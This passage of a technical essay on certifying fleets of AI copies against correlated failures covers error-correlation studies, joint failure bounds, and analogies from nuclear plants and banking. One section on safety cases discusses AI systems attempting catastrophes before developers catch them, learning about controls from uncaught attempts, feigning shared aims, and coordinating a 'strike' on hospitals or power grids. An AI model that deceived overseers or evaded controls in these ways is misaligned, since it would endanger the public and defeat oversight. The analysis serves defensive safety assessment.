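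In a handoff, the first agent's failure can cause the second's by giving it bad input. Secondary tests removed this link by giving each agent the mission separately and never showing it the others' output. Failures were still most strongly associated when agents ran the same model. In a test with three agents, two ran Mistral Small throughout, and both failed on 83% to 85% of the missions where at least one of them failed. That range is a better guide to a fleet than 90%, because copies in a fleet don't necessarily pass work to one another.

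Chen found something similar on difficult multiple-choice questions, also in an unreviewed preprint. Errors were correlated at 0.80 across repeated answers from one model, and at 0.42 across answers from different models of similar accuracy. Neither result is surprising for models with the same weights, but these results show that randomness in the answers gives only limited protection.

Both agents in the experiment received the same task, so they shared all of its difficulties. Separate deployments share much less, since two cars in a fleet are usually at different junctions with different traffic. Suppose that two randomly chosen copies face the same task on 1% of days and unrelated tasks on all others. If the correlation between their failures is 0.92 on a shared task and the failure rate is the same in both cases, their overall correlation is 0.01 × 0.92, or about 0.009. Even with this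 low correlation, the fraction of 10,000 copies that fail on a given day would vary as much as it would for only about 108 independent copies.

The experiment also measured routine mistakes by mid-sized models that failed on more than a third of missions. The fleet in the running example fails 4,000 times less often, and its rare failures may have different causes. The 90% figure is strong evidence that two instances of one model make the same mistakes on the same task, but weak evidence about ρ for a fleet.

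### Different models on the same questions

Comparing models with different weights shows how much joint failure remains. Chen tested 67 language models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics questions. All 67 were wrong on 17 questions, or 5.2%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. A one-factor Gaussian model fitted to pairs of language models predicted that all 67 would be wrong on 2.1%. Fitting a separate correlation to each of the more than 2,000 pairs raised the prediction only to 2.3%.

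The observed rate is about 2.5 times the one-factor prediction, but it is based on only 17 questions. A wrong reference answer makes every model look wrong at once, so a few such errors would noticeably change the result. Other tests give similar evidence, but from even fewer joint failures. All 67 models failed on 13 of 298 harder mathematics questions, and 18 models all failed on 5 of 63 programming problems.

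How often every model fails on the same question depends heavily on the test's format. Each of 130 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. Chen then removed the answer options from the same set of questions. A panel of five AI judges found every model wrong on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results. With the options included, at least one model had been right on each of those 79.

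Lucky guesses probably explain much of this. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all would be wrong is about 1 in 3 million. A multiple-choice test can therefore hide a question that none of the models can answer. A car at a dark junction doesn't choose from four listed options, so an assessor should test a fleet in the same format as its actual work.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, ICML 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to have more strongly correlated errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their architectures and providers differed.

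The 60% figure measures how similar two models' wrong answers are when both fail. A fleet operator first needs to know how often both fail, which the figure doesn't measure. But it does help show whether they fail in the same way, which matters because comparing their outputs won't reveal an error if both give the same wrong answer.

### Programs written separately from one specification

Long before language models existed, software engineers tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the versions are all run and decide by majority vote. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They ran the programs on a million random inputs and found that failures coincided far more often than they would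 have if the programs had failed independently.

In the unreviewed preprint *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. Their 69 attempts combined five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed a 200-case screening test and were then run on a million random inputs, where 27 never failed and the worst failed 10,469 times.

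If each program had failed independently at its own rate, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429, 3.7 times as many. In each of the three languages, 419 inputs caused at least two programs to fail. A correlation between two programs can exist only if both failed at least once. Of the 146 such pairs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

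Most of the joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the program's fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Ambiguous wording in the specification caused some of the other errors. Changing the programming language or coding tool did not reliably prevent the same misunderstanding.

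Ron and colleagues found that majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs across all possible groups of three programs. Groups in which at least two programs shared the geometric mistake gained little. Exact copies of one deterministic program would gain nothing from voting on the same input, because they would all give the same answer.

### Use the right correlation in each formula

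The design effect depends on ρ, which the assessor calculates directly from 0/1 outcomes. The Gaussian tail formula instead uses the latent correlation r, which can be fitted to the observed share of joint failures. Statisticians call this estimate the *tetrachoric correlation*.

In Chen's mathematics test, the ordinary correlation averaged 0.53 and the tetrachoric correlation averaged 0.78. Using the ordinary correlation instead of the tetrachoric one lowered the predicted rate of joint failure from 2.1% to 0.16%, which produced the factor of 32 that Chen later corrected. On the programming problems, the same mistake raised the factor from about 3 to 17.

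It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and put the latent correlation into the formula for the effective sample size. If ρ is 0.1 and the matching latent correlation is 0.70, using 0.70 makes 10,000 copies seem equivalent to 1.4 independent ones instead of ten.

Rare failures also make the latent correlation hard to estimate. At δ = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.1, two given copies fail together about once in 100,000 days. Pooling all pairs gives many more joint failures, but most may come from the same few days.

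### Watch how the failure rate changes the statistics

Several common measures of association change with the failure rate, even if the underlying dependence stays the same. With a latent correlation of 0.5, the failure correlation is 0.33 if each copy fails on half of all days, but 0.023 if each fails once in 10,000 days. An assessor therefore can't use φ = 0.92 from agents that fail on more than a third of missions as ρ for a fleet that rarely fails.

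The ratio of observed joint failures to those expected under independence changes even more. In the same-model experiment it was about 2.5, which is almost the highest value possible at such high failure rates. In the earlier example of 10,000 cars, where each blackout stops 30% of them, two given cars fail together 1,800 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Yet ρ is 0.18 in that fleet, compared with 0.92 in the experiment.

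Unequal failure rates can reverse a comparison. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, the two agents had 79% of failures in common when one used a different vendor's model, and 74% when both used the same vendor's. The same vendor's replacement was a weaker model that often failed alone, which lowered the share, so these figures are not evidence that a second vendor makes failures more alike.

Another test in the same preprint shows how large the effect can be. The first agent used Grok 4.5, a much stronger model, and failed on 33 missions. The second agent failed on all of those and 80 others. The shared portion was only 29% (33 of 113), although the overlap was as large as the failure rates allowed. The odds ratio rose to about 1,500.

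The odds ratio is less sensitive to differences in failure rates, so it is usually better for comparing pairs of agents. However, Grok never failed alone, so the plain formula would have divided by zero, and the estimate of 1,500 depends on a small correction. The researchers advise against comparing the size of this estimate with the results of the main tests. They also disclosed that they decided to emphasize the odds ratio only after seeing the reversal. On the measure they had registered, the same model still produced a stronger association than the different vendor's model.

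### Decide what independence should mean

Any claim that systems fail together too often needs a baseline. The simplest baseline uses only average accuracy. If two models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors are independent, then both are right or both are wrong with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). But models may agree more often than this just because some questions are harder than others.

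In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) added question difficulty to the baseline. They used a method from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty. With this baseline, the excess correlation shrank considerably on two sets of benchmark results, one with 72 models and one with 451, and in some cases became slightly negative.

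The choice of models also affected the result. Jo and colleagues trained 57 simple models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and tend to make similar mistakes. When the researchers analysed the forests alone, they found almost no excess correlation, but it appeared once they added other kinds of model. With only forests, their method inferred difficulty from the forests' own errors, so a case that every forest got wrong was counted as hard rather than as a sign of correlation.

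They also proved that, for any pattern of joint failure, some baseline can explain it away. Every joint distribution has hidden factors that, once fixed, make the models independent. Fixing Z likewise makes copies in a fleet independent, as long as Z includes everything they share.

Deciding whether to adjust for difficulty is easier for an assessor of a fleet than for a researcher comparing models. A blackout is the fleet's equivalent of a hard question, and adjusting for its difficulty would remove the joint failures the assessor is trying to count. The baseline for joint failure should therefore use only the average failure rate.

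A baseline that includes difficulty also helps decide whether to replace some copies with a different model. If every available model fails in a blackout, a mixed fleet will also fail in one. In an unreviewed preprint, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for signs of which models differ in useful ways. They used a compression program to measure how much structure the written answers of 38 models shared. They then counted the wrong answers the models shared on ten other benchmarks, beyond the number expected by chance.

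The excess was about half as large for the least similar pairs as for the most similar. Tieman and Markou adjusted for wrong answers that attract many models, but they used only average error rates to estimate how often both models would err by chance. Some of the remaining excess may therefore come from questions that are hard for every model, where using a different model would not help.

Assessors need to choose the mix of test cases as carefully as the baseline. If an assessor tests the fleet only in blackouts that each stop 30% of the cars, the failure probability is the same in every test case. The measured ρ is then zero, even though about 3,000 of the 10,000 cars would fail in every blackout. To estimate ρ for the fleet in service, the assessor has to weight each condition by how often it occurs in practice.

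One unusual system can also distort a comparison. In the repetition of Knight and Leveson's experiment, the worst program failed so often that it accounts for roughly 85 of the 115 joint failures expected if the programs failed independently. Removing it would lower the expected number to about 30 but leave at least 419 of the observed joint failures. The excess would rise from 3.7-fold to about 13-fold, even though the other 47 programs' behavior would be unchanged.

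Keeping the raw counts is safer than storing only a correlation. For each test scenario, the assessor should record the condition, how many copies took part and how many failed, and note separately how often the condition occurs in service. Anyone can then recalculate the correlation with a different baseline or use the counts directly in a certificate for the whole fleet.

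## State and prove a bound on the whole fleet

The per-copy bound in the running example allows 50 or more of the 10,000 cars to fail together on one day in 50, since nδ/k = 1/50. An operator who wants to promise more needs a *joint bound*, a guarantee about how many copies fail together. The operator must first choose what to limit, because a fleet can meet a badly chosen limit and still face the main danger.

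### Forms of joint bound

The simplest joint bound limits one size of failure:

P(K ≥ k) ≤ η,

where η is the highest acceptable probability per day. It suits harm with a threshold, such as the 600 cars that staff could rescue before their batteries ran out. But it ignores everything on either side of k. A fleet that meets this limit and the per-copy bound could still stop 599 cars about once in 20 months. And once 600 cars have failed, the other 9,400 can fail at no cost to the bound. A developer who optimized the whole fleet against this limit would face the same incentive as Basak and Shapiro's investor, who buys no protection in the most expensive states.

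An operator can instead set a limit for every size:

P(K ≥ k) ≤ g(k) for every k from 1 to n.

This suits harm that passes several thresholds. It also helps when nobody knows the harm function well, because it bounds expected harm for any h that never falls as k rises:

E[h(K)] = Σ_{k=1}^{n} [h(k) − h(k−1)] · P(K ≥ k) ≤ Σ_{k=1}^{n} [h(k) − h(k−1)] · g(k).

An operator could get around such a limit by dividing the fleet on paper. Ten fleets of 1,000 cars might each meet the limit, even though all 10,000 cars run the same policy and would stop in the same blackout.

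The operator can also limit *expected shortfall*, the average harm over the worst fraction α of days, where the operator chooses α. This suits harm that keeps growing with the number of failures, such as time spent waiting for help. The operator has to apply it to harm rather than to the number of failures. Suppose one fleet stops 100 random cars on one day in 100, and another stops all 10,000 on one day in 10,000. Each has one expected failure a day, and all its failures fall within the worst 1% of days, so the average number of failures on those days is the same for both fleets, 1/0.01 = 100.

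Measuring harm by waiting time distinguishes the two fleets. If staff clear ten cars a minute, the expected shortfall is about 500 vehicle-minutes for the first fleet and 50,000 for the second. But if recovery is impossible after some number of failures, we can only guess the harm beyond that point, and the expected shortfall depends on that guess. A limit on P(K ≥ k) is then easier to defend.

### Limits on large accidents at industrial plants

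Safety regulators have set limits of this kind for decades. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives one guideline for individuals and another for large accidents. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable for members of the public who have it imposed on them in the wider interest of society. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE reasons that a low average risk to each individual can add up to a total that society won't accept, which also applies to fleets.

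The figure of 1 in 5,000 came from a political judgment by ministers that the risk from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames was just tolerable after improvements. HSE had studied the installations using *FN-curves*, which plot the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people against N. HSE says that its limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so a fleet of AI systems would need its own figure.

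HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, extended this single point to a limit for every N. ("ALARP" means as low as reasonably practicable, and COMAH is the set of regulations on major accident hazards.) It assumed a line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes, which limits the yearly frequency to at most 0.01/N. The Netherlands has used a steeper guideline for hazardous sites, 0.001/N². For accidents that kill at least 50 people, it gives 1 in 2.5 million a year, 500 times stricter than the British limit.

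The fleet bound nδ/k also has a slope of −1, so a limit of the form C/k adds protection only if C is below nδ. A limit of the form C/k² becomes relatively stricter as k grows, which makes sense if one large accident is worse than the same number of deaths in separate accidents.

British guidance is inconsistent on that question. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* cites guidance that decisions about safety measures should reflect the risk of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". The withdrawn guidance reports that research had questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight, and it prefers the expected number of deaths as a measure. But that number can be the same for a fleet that fails all at once and one that fails a car at a time. The same document says that HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk, so the British limit is a better model for the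 form of a joint bound than for its enforcement.

### One reactor or a whole site

Nuclear safety targets have traditionally applied to single reactors. A common benchmark for existing reactors is severe core damage no more than once in 10,000 years. Such a target doesn't set a separate limit on how often several reactors melt down together. In March 2011, one tsunami knocked out power supplies at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its six reactors melted down. After the accident, the International Atomic Energy Agency published methods for assessing all the reactors on a site together, including the hazards and equipment they share.

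A site also needs limits that depend on the number of damaged reactors or the amount of radiation released, just as a fleet needs limits that depend on k. Suppose a site has six reactors, each exactly at the benchmark. The site has a meltdown about once in 1,700 years if no two reactors ever melt down together, but only once in 10,000 years if all six always do. A limit on the frequency of *any* core damage would therefore make the site that loses every reactor at once look safer.

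### From a conditional bound to a joint bound

To prove a joint bound, an operator can start from a *conditional bound*, which limits a copy's failure probability within each state of the shared conditions, not only on average over them. Let G be a set of shared states, and suppose that

- in every state in G, each copy fails with probability at most δ′;
- Z lies outside G with probability at most η;
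- once Z is fixed, the copies fail independently.

Then

P(K ≥ k) ≤ η + P(B ≥ k),

where B is binomial with n trials and probability δ′.

The proof splits the days into those outside G and those inside it:

P(K ≥ k) = P(K ≥ k and Z ∉ G) + P(K ≥ k and Z ∈ G).

Days outside G contribute at most η to P(K ≥ k), even if every copy fails on all of them. For days inside G, fix a state z and let p_i(z) be the probability that copy i fails in it. Give each copy its own independent random number U_i, uniform between 0 and 1, and say that the copy fails if U_i < p_i(z). Each copy then fails with the correct probability, and the copies remain independent. Let B be the number of copies with U_i < δ′. Since p_i(z) is never above δ′, every copy that fails is counted in B, so K ≤ B. Hence P(K ≥ k | Z = z) ≤ P(B ≥ k) for every z in G, and the average over those states is also at most P(B ≥ k).

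The copies don't need equal failure probabilities. Parked cars may be much safer than cars at junctions, as long as none exceeds δ′.

Take n = 10,000 and k = 50. The average bound δ = 0.0001 guarantees only that 50 or more cars fail on at most 2% of days. Now suppose that the operator proves a limit of δ′ = 0.001 in every state in G. This is ten times weaker as a number, and it allows ten expected failures a day. But the chance that a binomial count with mean 10 reaches 50 is about 2 in 10^19, so

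P(K ≥ 50) ≤ η + 0.0000000000000000002.

If η is 0.0001, the joint bound is 200 times lower than the 2% bound that follows from the average. The operator should also keep the average bound, since it limits the expected number of failures to one a day.

The margin between nδ′ and k does much of the work:

| Limit δ′ in every state in G | Expected failures at that limit | Chance of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
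| 0.001 | 10 | about 2 in 10^19 |
| 0.002 | 20 | about 1 in 80 million |
| 0.003 | 30 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.005 | 50 | about 1 in 2 |

The earlier blackout example shows how to choose G. Blackouts occur on 2 days in 10,000 and stop each car with probability 0.3. On other days, each car fails with probability 0.00004. If G contains every day without a blackout, η is 0.0002 and the binomial term is negligible, so the bound is about 0.0002, which is almost exactly the true probability that 50 or more cars fail. To lower the bound, the developers would have to reduce the failure probability during a blackout from 0.3 to about 0.001, so that G could include blackout days.

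The conditional bound also accounts for the policy that fails whenever a public lottery draws 0000. If Z includes the lottery digits, the state 0000 lies outside G and adds 0.0001 to η.

Without a formal proof, an operator can test the conditional bound one state at a time. Showing with 95% confidence that a car fails with probability below 0.001 in a given state takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Testing ten states, with 95% confidence that all ten results hold together, takes about 5,300 such trials per state. An operator can run that many blackouts in a simulator, but a city might have one only every few years.

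### Where the proof can break

**An omitted shared condition.** Suppose the list of shared states omits faulty map updates, one day in 1,000 brings an update that stops every car, and cars never fail for any other reason. In each listed state, a car then fails with probability 0.001, so tests of single cars confirm δ′. But all 10,000 cars fail together on one day in 1,000, while the certificate gives a probability of η plus 2 in 10^19. The cars are not independent given the listed states, and without independence, δ′ = 0.001 guarantees only an upper bound of nδ′/k = 20%, ten times the bound from the original δ.

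One check is to compare days in the same listed state. If the copies are independent and their failure probabilities stay fixed, the variance of K can't exceed its mean. A larger variance would reveal a missing condition, but only if that condition occurs during the test. If faulty updates happen on one day in 1,000, a 100-day test would miss them about 90% of the time.

**Failures that spread.** Robotaxis that block other robotaxis also break the independence assumption. If an operator can show that each initial failure leads to at most m failures in total, including itself, the proof still works with a smaller threshold:

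P(K ≥ k) ≤ η + P(B ≥ k/m).

For k = 50 and δ′ = 0.001, the binomial term rises to about 0.00005 if each failed car stops at most one more. If each initial failure can stop five cars in total, ten initial failures are enough to reach 50, and the term rises to 54%. Reducing δ′ to 0.0001 lowers the 54% to about 1 in 9 million. The adjustment requires the operator to prove a cap on the spread, which would be hard for agents that can recruit others, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

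**The estimate of η may be wrong.** Even in the best case, where the binomial term is negligible, the bound is only as good as this estimate. The earlier estimate for blackouts was 0.0002 a day, but its 95% interval reached 0.0006, and a certificate should use the upper figure. The operator must also allow for dangerous conditions that nobody has listed. If ten years of comparable service contained no unlisted condition that would have stopped many cars, the daily probability of such conditions is below about 0.0008 with 95% confidence.

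Adding the two gives η = 0.0014, a cautious figure that is still 14 times lower than the 2% from the average bound. The blackout figure is too low with probability at most 2.5%, and the figure for unlisted conditions with probability at most 5%, so both hold with at least 92.5% confidence. Errors in δ′ would reduce that confidence further. More than half of η comes from unidentified conditions, so better blackout records would lower it only a little.

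### Why data can't guarantee safety for every input

Proving a failure limit for every possible input would remove the need for the list of states, but statisticians have shown that data alone can't provide this kind of guarantee in a closely related problem. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) studied methods that predict a range for an unknown value, such as how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. As with the image classifiers described earlier, a method that is right for 95% of patients overall can still fail for one group, such as everyone under 25.

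Barber and colleagues restate an earlier result about methods that guarantee, without assumptions about the data, that each patient's predicted range has a 95% chance of containing the outcome. If the patients' features vary continuously, the ranges must have infinite average length, which makes them useless. This is because a finite sample can't rule out an abrupt change in outcomes at one patient's exact combination of age and symptoms. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still lists this as a fundamental limit.

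A weaker goal is 95% accuracy within every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A method that is right for 99.5% of all patients meets this goal, because errors for more than 5% of such a group would mean errors for more than 0.5% of all patients. This crude solution makes the ranges very wide, but Barber and colleagues proved that no assumption-free method can do much better.

The same arithmetic applies to a fleet. Suppose the operator wants a total probability below 0.0001 for the states in which a copy's failure probability exceeds 0.001. Bounding the average failure probability by 0.001 × 0.0001, or 1 in 10 million, would guarantee this. That bound is a thousand times stricter than δ.

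The theorem concerns prediction ranges, not policies. The closest equivalent of an infinitely wide range would be a policy that refuses to act. But a fleet has the same problem, because no test covers an input that has never occurred. At least two approaches avoid this problem. The first uses a fixed, finite list of groups, for which Barber and colleagues confirm that assumption-free guarantees are possible. The second makes assumptions, for example by proving the conditional bound within a world model of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues propose.

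The drawback of a finite list is that failures may not be independent within a listed state. Suppose the operator tests the single state "blackout" and finds a failure probability of 0.001, as required. This could be an average over mild blackouts, which stop no cars, and severe ones, which make up a tenth of blackouts and stop 1% of cars. About 100 cars would then fail together in every severe blackout, although according to the certificate 50 failures during a blackout are practically impossible. Splitting blackouts by severity makes independence more plausible, but each new state needs thousands of trials. A convincing certificate therefore needs a list detailed enough to make independence believable but short enough to test thoroughly.

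### A certificate from measured joint outcomes

An assessor who can't list the shared conditions may still have records of which components failed together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* uses such records to certify a group of AI agents without assuming anything about how their failures depend on each other. With m agents, there are 2^m possible patterns of success and failure. The method treats the probability of each pattern as an unknown and uses a linear program to find the lowest probability that all the agents succeed, consistent with how often single agents succeed and how often pairs or larger groups succeed together.

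To allow for sampling error, the program accepts a confidence interval for each measured rate instead of an exact value. With J rates, each interval gets 1/J of the total 5% error allowance, so all the true rates lie inside their intervals with probability at least 95%. When they do, the true distribution is one of the candidates, so the calculated minimum can't exceed the true probability of success. The minimum is also the best possible lower bound for those intervals, because some candidate attains it.

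In one test, four agents ran the same model on 717 missions, and all four succeeded on 53% of them. Using the success rates for single agents and pairs, the program certified a probability of at least 25% that all four succeed. Adding the rates for groups of three raised this bound to 41%. The certified figures are lower than the observed one because the bound must account for sampling error and for every form of dependence between the agents that is consistent with the measured rates.

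Fitting a single model of the dependence can give a higher figure, but more data can make that figure less reliable. In the earlier three-component example, a Gaussian model matches only the single and pairwise rates. When the researchers simulated that example, the model's 95% lower limit was valid in 36% of runs with 250 missions and in 1% of runs with 2,000. When the failures followed the Gaussian model, the limit was valid in 94% to 96% of runs. The linear program's limit was valid in all 1,600 runs.

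The program doesn't scale directly to a fleet. Ten thousand copies have 2^10,000 patterns, and the paper describes even a 50-stage pipeline as infeasible. The program also certifies that every component succeeds, whereas a fleet needs a limit on the chance of k or more failures.

Counting failures, without recording which copies fail, removes the computational problem. Let q_j be the probability that exactly j copies fail, and let π₂ be the probability that two randomly chosen copies both fail. The assessor can then

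maximize Σ_{j ≥ k} q_j

subject to Σ q_j = 1, Σ j · q_j = nδ and Σ j(j − 1) · q_j = n(n − 1) · π₂,

with every q_j at least 0. This has only 10,001 unknowns, and a computer can solve it quickly. But the answer is disappointing. For δ = 0.0001, a pairwise correlation of 0.1 and k = 50, the maximum is 1.8%, barely below the 2% that follows from δ alone. Pairs carry too little information about groups of 50.

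The original program is more useful when the fleet is divided into a few large parts. An assessor could treat ten cities as ten components and count a city as failed when at least 50 of its cars stop, which gives only 1,024 patterns. The assessor would still need records with enough bad days to estimate how often several cities fail together.

The other option is to count joint failures, meaning days on which k or more copies fail. An ordinary confidence limit is unreliable if the operator checks the results every day and stops when they look good. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* solves this with a series of imaginary bets. The operator starts with one unit of money and bets each day that no joint failure will occur, at odds that would be fair if its probability were η. If the true probability is η or higher every day, regardless of what happened on earlier days, the money has at most a 5%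 chance of ever reaching 20 units. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence that the probability is below η.

With η = 0.0001 and almost all the money staked each day, reaching 20 units takes about 30,000 clean days. That is the same 82 years as a test of fixed length, so with a clean record, being able to check daily adds almost no time. A single joint failure would wipe out nearly all the money. Smaller bets would leave more money after a failure but take longer to reach 20 units.

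The paper restricts its guarantees to the tested mix of tasks, the tested versions of the models and the tested arrangement of agents.

### The bound within a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could build one for an entire deployment, which may include millions of copies. The developer divides the deployment into *subsystems*, such as one copy and the software that monitors it. The argument first covers catastrophes that one subsystem could cause alone, and then those that arise from many subsystems together.

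For subsystems that act alone, the obvious formula for the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance for each. Clymer and colleagues reject it, partly because developers can react to a failed attempt. Suppose that they shut everything down as soon as they catch an AI system attempting something catastrophic. The outcome then depends on whether an attempt succeeds before they catch one. If the attempts are independent, that probability is

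P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)].

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 49% chance of being caught by the developers, an AI system that keeps trying has a 2% chance of succeeding before they catch it. Real attempts may not be independent, since an AI system that fails without being caught may learn about the controls.

This protection depends on attempts coming one after another. If 100 such attempts happen at once, and each independently has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 63%. Clymer and colleagues therefore assess large-scale misbehaviour separately. They ask which catastrophes many systems could cause more easily than one, whether the systems could carry them out, and whether they would. Their examples include simultaneous cyberattacks and a "strike" by AI systems that run hospitals or power grids.

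They also want developers to list possible causes of large-scale correlated behaviour and rule them out. The causes they discuss are AI systems that pretend to share their developers' aims, and malicious prompts or dangerous ideas that spread from one system to another. A blackout fits neither part of their assessment well. Analysing collective strategies would miss it because the cars don't interact, and analysing one car at a time would miss that they all stop together. A safety case for a fleet therefore needs a separate claim about shared conditions, supported by evidence for G, δ′, η and independence.

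The claim also has to cover the whole deployment, for which Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. If 50 simultaneous failures counted as a catastrophe, η = 0.0001 a day would give a probability of about 3.6% over one year. Meeting 0.1% over that year would require a daily η of about 2.7 in a million. An operator would need about 3,000 years without an unlisted condition to show by observation alone that such conditions are that rare. At that level of safety, the developer has to limit how many copies any single condition can reach, including conditions nobody has thought of.

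## Change the deployment so that fewer copies fail together

An operator can't make blackouts rarer, but can change what a blackout does to the fleet. Suppose condition c occurs with probability f_c per day, reaches m_c copies and makes each of them fail with probability p_c. It then adds about

f_c · h(m_c · p_c)

to the expected daily harm, where h is the harm curve. Precautions and fallbacks lower the failure probability p_c. Caps lower m_c, the number of copies exposed. Reserve capacity lowers the harm h for a given number of failures. Diversity lowers the dependence between copies by giving them different weaknesses. Each condition then stops fewer copies, but more conditions may stop some of them.

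### Give groups of copies different precautions

In the example with four precautions, the best policy for a single car omits the precautions against blackouts and floods, so a blackout or a flood stops all 10,000 cars. Suppose the developer trains two policies instead. Half the cars omit the precautions against blackouts and sensor faults, which saves 11 per car each day. The other half omit the precautions against floods and sensor faults, which saves 9. Both policies stay within the allowance of 0.0001.

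The average saving falls from 14 to 10, which reduces the fleet's total saving by 40,000 a day. A blackout now stops one half of the fleet and a flood stops the other half, each as often as before. The table compares this split fleet with three fleets that each run a single policy. For the last column, we assume that staff clear ten cars a minute and that there is no battery limit.

| Precautions omitted | Average saving per car | Cars stopped by a blackout | Cars stopped by a flood | Expected failures per day | Expected wait (vehicle-minutes per day) |
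|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout and flood, all cars | 14 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.9 | 450 |
| Half blackout and sensor, half flood and sensor | 10 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.95 | 113 |
| Blackout and sensor, all cars | 11 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.9 | 200 |
| Pedestrian, all cars | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Splitting the fleet cuts the expected wait to a quarter, although expected failures rise slightly. But at least 5,000 cars still stop together about once in 30 years. If every car instead omits only the blackout and sensor precautions, the operator saves more than with the split fleet, and mass stoppages happen only about once in 68 years, but each one stops all 10,000 cars. The choice between these two fleets depends on whether 10,000 stopped cars are much worse than 5,000.

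The developer can't get the split by training twice with the same δ, because both runs would probably omit the blackout and flood precautions. Each group needs its own conditional bound, such as a failure probability of at most 0.001 during a flood for the cars that omit the blackout precaution. The operator also has to mix the groups within each district, because if all the cars in a district can't handle a blackout, a blackout there stops every one of them.

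The split is also hard to maintain. An operator who compares the two policies car by car will see savings of 11 and 9, and may move the whole fleet to the first. The split does not protect against weaknesses that both policies have, such as a blind spot or a dependence on the same map server.

### When more groups mean more disasters

Now suppose a fleet consists of ten groups of 1,000 cars, and each group fails in its own separate condition, which has probability 0.0001 per day. If no two conditions occur on the same day, the cars never all fail at once. But the daily probability that some group fails is 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001, ten times the probability of failure in a fleet where one condition stops every car. The expected number of car failures is one a day in both fleets.

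Dividing the fleet into ten groups helps if a disaster requires more than 1,000 failures, but makes disasters more likely if 1,000 are enough. In the second case, disasters are as frequent as they can be in any fleet that meets the per-copy bound.

The number of groups therefore matters a great deal near a threshold. In the battery example, remote staff can rescue at most 600 cars in time. With 16 groups of 625 cars, any group's failure exceeds that number, which happens about once in 625 days. With 17 groups of at most 589 cars, it takes two groups failing on the same day. If the groups' conditions are independent, the probability is about

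(17 × 16 / 2) × 0.0001² = 0.00000136,

or once in 2,000 years. A single policy would exceed the threshold about once in 27 years, so 16 groups are far worse than no diversity and 17 are far better. An operator should not rely on such a fine margin, because the threshold is only an estimate and one storm could easily trigger several groups' conditions. A sensible design keeps each group well below the threshold. If that would take more distinct policies than the developer can build, stopping halfway may be worse than not starting.

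### The same problem in banking

Banks also have to choose between making each bank safer and keeping the banks different. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, shows that diversification makes each bank less likely to fail but a systemic crisis more likely. Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020), in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, work through Wagner's model of two banks and two assets. The assets' values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and s, and a bank fails if its portfolio is worth less than d.

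If each bank holds a different asset, each fails with probability q = d/s, and both fail with probability q². If each bank holds half of each asset, a bank fails when the assets' average value is below d, which has probability 2q² as long as q is at most 1/2. But the two portfolios are now identical, so if one bank fails, both do. With q = 0.1, each bank's chance of failing drops from 10% to 2%, while the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 2%.

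Diversification is still attractive unless a joint failure is very costly. If one bank failing alone costs 1 and a joint failure costs H, separate portfolios have an expected cost of 0.18 + 0.01H and identical ones 0.02H, so separate portfolios are better only if H exceeds 18. At q = 0.0001, H would have to exceed about 20,000.

A developer has a similar choice between combining the outputs of two models in every car and running each model in half the cars. Combining them might make each car's failures rarer, but all the cars would share the remaining weaknesses. The banking result is a reason to check both options against the harm curve, since reducing the risk from each car can increase the risk from the fleet as a whole.

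Cadenas and colleagues accept Wagner's calculation but dispute what regulators should conclude from it. They argue that diversification reduces each bank's value at risk under the conditions they consider most relevant, and also reduces the system's. They measure the system's risk by adding the two banks' positions. An even exchange of assets leaves this total unchanged, so by this measure it doesn't raise the chance of a combined loss.

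Adding two banks' positions together makes sense if one bank's surplus can cover the other's losses. It doesn't suit a fleet of cars, because a car that drives well can't offset one that blocks a junction. The probability of joint failure is the better measure for a fleet.

*Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* (Goodhart and Wagner, 2012) argues that the Basel III bank rules neglect how similar large banks are in their markets and activities. A regulator of AI fleets could make the same mistake by certifying each policy separately, because it would not learn from any single certificate that several companies' policies fail in the same conditions.

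### Force the differences that matter

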